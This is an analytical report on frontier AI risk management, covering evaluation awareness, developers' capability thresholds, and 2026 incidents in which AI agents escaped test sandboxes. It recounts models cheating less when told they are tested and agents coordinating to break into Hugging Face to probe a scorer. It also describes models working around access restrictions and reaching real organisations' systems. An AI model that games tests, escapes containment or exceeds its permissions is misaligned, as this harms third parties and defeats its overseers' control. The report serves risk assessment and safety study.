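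*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that estimates how much models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. The experiment put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. The sentence made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

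That difference affects how likely a tester is to catch the cheating. In five independent runs, a model that cheats 34 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of being caught at least once, while a model that cheats 7 percent of the time has a 30 percent chance. The experiment took a couple of days and used one added sentence in one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But another of peralice's findings supports it. On a benchmark of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw.

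Better test results can therefore come from better training or from greater awareness of the tests. Models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's evaluations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which was responsible. The scores alone can't settle this, because either could produce them.

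Test awareness distorts tests of propensity the most. A model that recognises a test of honesty can pass by being honest until the test ends. Recognising a biology exam doesn't supply the answers, so it lowers the score only if the model deliberately underperforms. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In the Bayes example, this is like a catch rate of 10 percent, where the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often and a pass leaves the risk at its original 20 percent.

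### Tests that models outgrow

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, as of November 2026, time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that doubling rate, models would catch up with a test whose hardest tasks are four times as long as their current horizon in about seven months. Timing skilled people on tasks that take several days, to provide a human comparison for the next test, could take up much of that time.

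METR also added tasks that a computer can't mark automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are informative because the models' scores can still rise. However, the results depend on human graders, and a poor score could reflect weak elicitation rather than a real limit on what the models can do.

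This matters for deciding whether a model can automate AI research. That work includes code that a computer can check, but also choices, such as which research direction to pursue, that may take months to prove right or wrong. In its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on one machine-learning task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. It was much less firm about full automation of AI research, which it thought unlikely but was "uncertain" about.

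### A threshold that is hard to define

So far the examples have assumed that everyone knows what a dangerous model is and that the only difficulty is spotting one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that the definition can be a problem too. The company has reworded it repeatedly:

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Such models could bring rapid advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate them |
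| March 2025 | Split it into fully automating entry-level AI research and dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling" | To clarify which abilities call for safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Specified that doubling the rate of progress refers to overall AI capabilities | Readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Specified that constant or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and such a trend might simply continue |

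The threshold became hard to apply between the second and third changes. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the entry-level version, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy, which now referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company had to clarify this wording in April.

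The current threshold has two alternative conditions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if computing power and algorithmic efficiency together normally improved a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, the second condition would require roughly an 81-fold improvement.

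The July change shows how a listed sign could fail to appear even with perfect measurement. Suppose good research ideas became so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools doubled it again. Researchers would then depend heavily on AI, but the overall pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic excludes this case because it is looking for runaway acceleration. But a regulator worried about how much of the research AI now does would want a different sign.

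Both clarifications in 2026 adopted the reading that is harder for a model to meet. Anthropic says the April change brought the text closer to what it had intended, and that may well be true. But Anthropic both writes the threshold and decides when its models have crossed it, and outsiders have no precise earlier wording to hold it to.

By the autumn, the wording mattered in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. In early November, METR published a much deeper investigation. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably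 responsible for most of the acceleration. The threshold of two is well inside that interval.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic told prospective investors that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

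### Can a safety margin absorb the error?

Defenders of thresholds have a good reply to much of this, which is that every measurement has some error and engineers allow for it by leaving a margin. Karnofsky's buffer is one such margin. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to account for the limits of their assessments (Apollo Research, 2026).

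In the Bayes example, suppose that a lower pass mark raises the catch rate from 70 to 90 percent, but the test now clears only 70 percent of safe models. The risk after a pass drops from 7.7 percent to 3.4 percent. Out of 1,000 models, the number of safe ones that set off the alarm triples, from 80 to 240, and more than half of all alarms are now false. Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens after an alarm. Extra testing is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, but a long pause in development for every false alarm would be a heavy one, and it would give a developer a strong motive to explain the next alarm away.

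Anthropic's 2023 policy set a cautious threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A year later, the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, didn't warrant ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more investigation. That may have been the right correction, since the original threshold could have triggered safeguards that weren't needed. But a conservative threshold protects people only as long as the developer keeps it.

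Choosing the size of a margin is also difficult. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company later admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict a buffer. It replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

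A lower pass mark also works only if dangerous models score at least a little worse than safe ones. It can compensate for noise or moderately weak elicitation, but it does little about a model that recognises the test and behaves perfectly, because that model's score would meet even the strictest pass mark.

A developer can deal with that case by putting the margin in the safeguards instead, and applying them even when tests haven't shown they are necessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes such a margin. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than earlier models, the company set a "wider safety margin" for the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and accepted that they would also block some harmless ones. Fable 5.1's filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger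 than those on Opus 5. Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 5.5 three weeks later and called the wider margin temporary, while it worked to reduce false alarms.

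## What did the incidents of summer 2026 reveal about lists?

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. OpenAI did this in July 2026 for a test of hacking ability, and the models escaped the test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had tracked this type of danger since 2023, but no threshold in its policy prevented the break-in. Less than a month after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the policy's highest cybersecurity threshold. In this case, a threshold did slow the model's development before release.

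### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had run the whole attack. The company had logged more than 17,000 of their actions but didn't know whose model was behind them. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

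The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandboxes shared.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model,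 with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI says in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents and that most of them "went nowhere".

OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR gives a different explanation. Many agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the answer that would count as proof of success. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

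METR's counts are probably more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began during ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent that needed online files for a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were getting online, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

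On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents had set up a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the shared service offline. Responders then discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the holes they knew about, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July outage hadn't understood that agents were coordinating.

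OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, it ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company considered these its riskiest workloads because they combined advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. The monitors didn't cover the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what the monitors needed to find.

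On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only on 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its research systems led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

### Where did the list fail?

A framework can use a fixed list for any of five things: harms, routes to harm, capabilities, tests and safeguards. The harm in these incidents was on OpenAI's list, since cybersecurity was one of the four categories in its 2023 framework.

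The company also had capability thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the High threshold but not the next one, Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
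- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

After the break-in, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's technical report lends this some support, saying that autonomous agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Yet OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has placed at Critical.

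Both statements could be true if hundreds of agents together did what one couldn't do alone. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached by itself. If so, a threshold applied to models one at a time can miss a danger that comes from many copies working together.

The way this harm came about was less familiar than the harm itself, because cyber policies are usually written with a malicious user in mind and nobody asked for this attack. OpenAI had at least partly foreseen that harm could arise this way, since its 2023 framework also tracked model autonomy. But its published accounts give no indication that the agents' behaviour in May and June crossed a threshold that required anyone to act.

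ExploitGym was designed to measure what models could do, and its scores would have revealed little about what they did when they got stuck. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A propensity test that used only solvable tasks might have missed the behaviour.

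OpenAI later built a suitable test, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checking whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Sol's result suggests that a fairly simple test could have exposed the danger before July. Astra's result is harder to interpret, because newer models are better at recognising tests and this test imitates a famous incident.

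The list failed most clearly on safeguards. OpenAI had protections that might well have prevented the attack, but it had applied them to products and the workloads it considered riskiest. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

If-then commitments are hard to apply to the tests themselves, because a developer has to test a model to find out which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards during development once a model is Critical, but running a cyber test is one of the ways to discover that it is. A developer could address this with Karnofsky's idea of a buffer, by containing every cyber test as if the model might already be at the next threshold.

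### Was it just poor security?

Many of the causes would be familiar to any security team. OpenAI's agents shared login credentials, a supporting service gave them a path to the internet, and testing resumed two days after responders found that an intruder had taken control of that service. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, security researcher Hamiel (2026) urged his colleagues to put the incident in perspective.

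AI safety researchers had been warning about such incidents for years, as Fortune (2026) noted the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had long forecast. OODA Loop's *What Happened* criticizes OpenAI more harshly, claiming that models were already sharing ways to hack and cheat during training, when OpenAI couldn't blame a cyber test, and that OpenAI kept training them on that basis.

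This reading is right about the most important point, that anyone writing a list in 2025 could have included "a model escapes from its sandbox". The incident is therefore poor evidence that the worst dangers are impossible to foresee. OpenAI calls the combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents "rare and unexpected", but a policy can require a stronger sandbox without predicting the details of an escape. The case fits Karnofsky's argument that protections against a listed danger often work against others too.

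Better security would have contained the agents without changing what they were inclined to do. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent quickly joined in. Many had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. A developer that fixed only the sandbox would still have models that behaved this way, and would depend on every later sandbox being secure.

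The warnings in May and June also complicate the case for open-ended investigation. OpenAI's staff noticed something that wasn't on any list, which is the purpose of such an investigation, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't learn what it meant. As part of its remedy, OpenAI is writing a new list that defines which behaviours must be escalated, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has to respond. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

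### Astra reaches a threshold

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and said so publicly the next day. It had first published the framework in December 2023, long before any model came close to this level. The threshold therefore worked as supporters of lists hope, because OpenAI had identified a serious danger years in advance and acted on it before release, without waiting to be sure that Astra had reached that level.

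OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

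On 1 September OpenAI confirmed, based on several tests, that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material before, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

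OpenAI also decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Astra, which has Critical abilities, still complied with about one request in twelve, so OpenAI depends on its filters and account checks to stop those requests. The threshold forced a delay and a review, but OpenAI still judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

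### What caused the August slowdown?

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons, but news reports differed on which mattered. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) linked the pause to the break-in, while eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* linked it to the threshold.

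OpenAI's later posts make it possible to separate most of the measures:

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model behind the attack | Break-in |
| Pausing research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Break-in |
| Monitoring all training and testing with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Break-in |
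| Holding back the largest planned run until 28 August | Both |
| Pausing Astra work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements | Threshold |
| Monitoring all other use of Astra with tools | Threshold |
| Delaying Astra's release to strengthen protection against misuse | Threshold |

The two-week pause can be attributed to the break-in because OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had stopped training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The wider monitoring can be too, since it covers models that are only at the High threshold. The delay to the largest run is harder to attribute to one event. The run was for a future version of Astra, but OpenAI held it back while setting new safety and security requirements for training, which both events had made more urgent.

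So the most drastic measures followed from an event that had not triggered any threshold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models, and it says the security work significantly delayed its research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

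The break-in may also have made OpenAI apply the threshold more cautiously. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra 17 days after admitting that its models had attacked another company, when politicians and the press were watching closely. Astra took no part in that attack, although a different model from the same family was among those that got into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have read the same test results as cautiously under less scrutiny.

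### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs going back to April and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Defense One (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models identified its target as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

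Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but that rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it could, because many of the runs may have had no route to the internet.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation during a similar test. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said in a letter that the incident raised questions about how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during testing. At both companies, the models got online because of a mistake in setting up the test, whereas OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier. Both companies also used the same outside tester, Irregular, so their incidents aren't fully independent evidence about how models behave.

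All three companies were testing an ability on their lists when the harm occurred, so a test for a listed danger can cause harm. Astra shows that a threshold written years earlier can slow a developer down. The cases are too few to show how often either happens, and they came to light because something went wrong or a company chose to announce it. The number of earlier incidents is also unknown. Anthropic found all three of its cases within a day of starting to look, and neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything.

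## How does empirical risk assessment work?

In June 2026, responders at OpenAI saw that agents had set up a message board, and the cyber tests continued. Empirical risk assessment connects an unexpected observation like this one to a decision. Assessors search for hazards, work out how each could lead to harm, gather evidence about the actual model, estimate the risk and decide whether to go ahead. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if anything goes wrong, they search for hazards again.

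Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, turn these steps into a procedure for AI developers, borrowing heavily from aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They keep the if-then rules of a frontier safety policy but derive each rule from a stated limit on risk. They also want the developer to revise its analysis when someone finds a danger that it missed. While a model is still in training, its developer can build threat models, set thresholds and predict which safeguards the model will need. The developer then has to measure the finished model against the thresholds and search it for unexpected dangers.

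### Looking for hazards without a list

The search begins with dangers that others have already described. Campos and colleagues want developers to review the research literature and catalogues such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, to drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and to record why they dropped it. Under Meta's rule, by contrast, a danger counted only if Meta's staff could find a path to it and simulate it.

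A developer can look for dangers beyond those already published by examining how its own system fits together. Engineers have several techniques for this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led by researchers at Oxford, considers how well they apply to AI. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each property of a process. Chemical engineers might ask what happens if there is no flow through a pipe, and an AI developer could ask what happens if agents exchange more messages than it intended. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each part of the system could fail.

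Some accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for these. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every control action on the diagram, such as an order to stop a test, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here are the four, applied to OpenAI's cyber tests:

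| How a control action can be unsafe | Question for the analysts | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | What if agents behave strangely and nobody stops the run? | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| Somebody takes it when it is harmful | What if staff restart tests while agents still have a way out? | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day |
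| It comes at the wrong time | What if staff shut down the responsible model too late? | OpenAI traced the attack to its own models a week after it ended |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | What if staff stop investigating once the service works again? | Responders rebuilt the service, but the leaders handling the outage hadn't understood that agents were coordinating |

A team could have asked all four questions without foreseeing the message board, although the questions are much easier to write in hindsight. The diagram is a harder problem, because analysts examine the connections they have drawn, and the agents made one that nobody had drawn. The Oxford group similarly says that engineers developed these methods for bounded, predictable systems and that they are harder to apply to general-purpose AI. It considers how to handle complex interactions and unknown risks an unsolved problem.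 One adaptation it describes is to start from broad features of a model, such as its abilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use, and work out what harms could follow. This helps when nobody can list all of a system's uses, but the analysts still have to imagine the harms.

### Letting testers follow what they find

The other way to search is to study what the model does. Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and Campos and colleagues call it open-ended when testers can look beyond categories fixed in advance. They give long context, the ability to read very long documents, as an example of what such testers might discover. A threat model may assume that an AI system helps with biological weapons by using knowledge from its training. But if a user can supply that knowledge in a long document, a model that knows little biology could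 still be dangerous. Once testers notice this, the developer has to change the threat model and assess the risk again.

Campos and colleagues want both internal and outside testers, with enough expertise, time and access to explore the system methodically. They also want the developer to promise not to suppress what the testers find. Most findings will be minor, so the developer sorts them in stages and fully analyzes only those that still look serious. At an early stage, a team might draw a fishbone diagram, which works backward from an event to its possible causes. The Oxford group reports that other researchers also find this diagram useful when uncertainty is high, but poorly suited to risks that arise from interactions such as competition between companies.

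An open-ended behavioural audit applies the same idea to how a model behaves. A person or an AI agent puts the model in varied situations, reads what it did, and follows up on anything odd. AI auditors can read far more than people can, but someone has to tell them what counts as odd, and that instruction can become a fixed checklist without anyone noticing.

Recent reviews have turned up behaviour that few people would have thought to write down. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

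- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved the websites of American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effect in the real world and were much less severe than the break-ins it had already disclosed.

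AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent would fit the result. If the true rate were 21 percent, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had nearly a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. The result is also specific to that set-up, and is weak evidence of how often the model would do this with its safeguards on.

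### From a hazard to a threat model

A finding becomes useful for decisions when someone works out how it could lead to harm, which Campos and colleagues call risk modelling. Nuclear and aviation engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure. An AI developer would break a path to harm into steps that it can measure separately. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal group might first use the model to find a flaw in a company's software and later install malware on the company's systems. Since nobody can model every path, the developer starts with those that look most severe and probable.

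That choice can leave out a kind of harm. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses the risk that bad aims arise in some running copies of a model and spread to others while people are using it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 don't mention this risk, and neither does Meta's report on Muse Spark, even though it combines its evidence into an overall assessment of loss of control. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos does discuss it, though Redwood found the discussion ad hoc. A few months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack after reading each other's messages, which shows that behaviour, at least, can spread from agent to agent.

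Developers can base threat models on past incidents. According to the Oxford review, public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they contain events that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or most severe. They also can't contain kinds of accidents that haven't happened yet. The review doesn't explain how developers could find such events systematically. Developers could partly fill this gap by adding near misses from their own logs, since OpenAI had weeks of them before July.

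### Pairing signs of danger with signs of protection

A developer needs a limit on risk before it can say how much evidence is enough. Campos and colleagues call this limit a *risk tolerance* and prefer to state it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and put a number only on its probability, for example at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the limit, as American aviation regulators do by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight.

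The developer then turns the limit into two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a sign of danger, such as a score on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a measure of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it stops. The threat model connects each KRI threshold to a matching KCI threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer will accept 0.02 extra successful attacks a year because of its model, or one every 50 years. Ten criminal groups try each year. At the KRI threshold, the model's unrestricted help would add 4 percentage points to each group's chance of success, which makes 0.4 extra attacks a year. Safeguards therefore have to prevent 95 percent of them:

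| Percentage points the model adds to each group's chance | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 98% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If the best available safeguards prevent only 90 percent of attacks, the developer can't build a model that adds more than 2 points. Campos and colleagues think this case is more realistic, because few safeguards exist for the most consequential risks and capability is the main thing a developer can still vary. A developer that can't meet the required KCI threshold has to pause development.

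Anthropic's LAB-Bench threshold was whether a model matched human performance on biology questions, which doesn't establish how dangerous a model that met it would be. Campos and colleagues want experts to choose tests whose results have a clearer meaning. For example, specialists could answer several rounds of surveys about which hacking task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. The answer would rest on expert judgement, but outsiders could see and dispute it.

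The pairing depends on the accuracy of its threat model. If 30 groups try each year instead of ten, a safeguard that prevents 95 percent of attacks leaves 0.06 attacks a year, three times the limit, even though both indicators still look satisfactory. There's also little evidence about how well the safeguards perform. The Oxford group points out that many of them are recent and some have no sustained record in real use, so a developer can't state their reliability as confidently as an engineer can state that of a safety valve.

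### Estimating what the search has missed

Campos and colleagues give developers a way to add new dangers to the analysis but no way to tell how many remain unidentified. Good-Turing estimation addresses a similar question. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this statistical method from their wartime work on German ciphers, and software testers use it to judge whether more testing is likely to find new kinds of bug.

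The Good-Turing estimate needs only two counts. Suppose auditors have recorded 200 findings and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all findings = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This works because, if the 200 findings were put in random order, the last one would be a new type only if no other finding shared its type. That is true of 12 of the 200, so the chance of the last finding being a new type is 6 percent. If auditors keep searching in the same way, they can expect at most about three new types in their next 50 findings, because each discovery leaves fewer types to find. The estimate is based on only 12 findings, so the true figure could easily be 3 percent or 9 percent.

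The estimate also depends on how auditors sort their findings. If they decide that six of the 12 rare types are variants of common ones, the estimate falls from 6 to 3 percent, even though they have learned nothing more about the model. It also measures only how often something new will turn up, not how harmful it will be, so the unseen 6 percent could be harmless quirks or could include a disastrous behaviour.

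The method assumes that past and future findings are random draws from the same mix, and this assumption fails for a new model. Greater ability makes new types of behaviour possible. A model that can read only a few pages cannot learn dangerous biology from a long document, so even a perfect count of its behaviours would give no warning that a later model might. Training also changes the mix, since developers try to remove the behaviours they found last time. If a model can recognise audits, some of its behaviours may never appear in the sample.

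Auditors can violate the assumption even if the model doesn't change, because they follow promising leads instead of sampling at random. If they spend a week on variants of one flaw, they add many findings of a familiar type and the estimate drops. A sensible developer would therefore start a new count for each model, keep a randomly chosen set of tests separate from the leads, and use the resulting estimate to decide when to keep searching. A high estimate is a good reason to continue, but a low one shows only that this method has stopped finding new types of flaw in this model.

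### The safety case and its critics

A developer still has to show that these estimates justify a decision. One way to do this is with a safety case, which breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, each with its own argument and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965.

In their example, the top claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they put two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, they make separate arguments based on what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards, and attach evidence to each argument.

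Feakins and colleagues think most published work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name but leaves out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers usually write the case after a model exists, and that it amounts to a claim that testers found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights are one check among many. In the same way, an AI safety case should include choices made before training, such as which data to leave out and whether a new design would make the model's written reasoning harder to follow.

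AI researchers can fairly reply that an engineer knows what each part of an engine is for, while nobody can trace a model's behaviour to design decisions in that way, so the argument has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI. But their complaint still holds, because the developer chooses the data, the training method and who gets access, and can explain those choices without understanding the model's inner workings.

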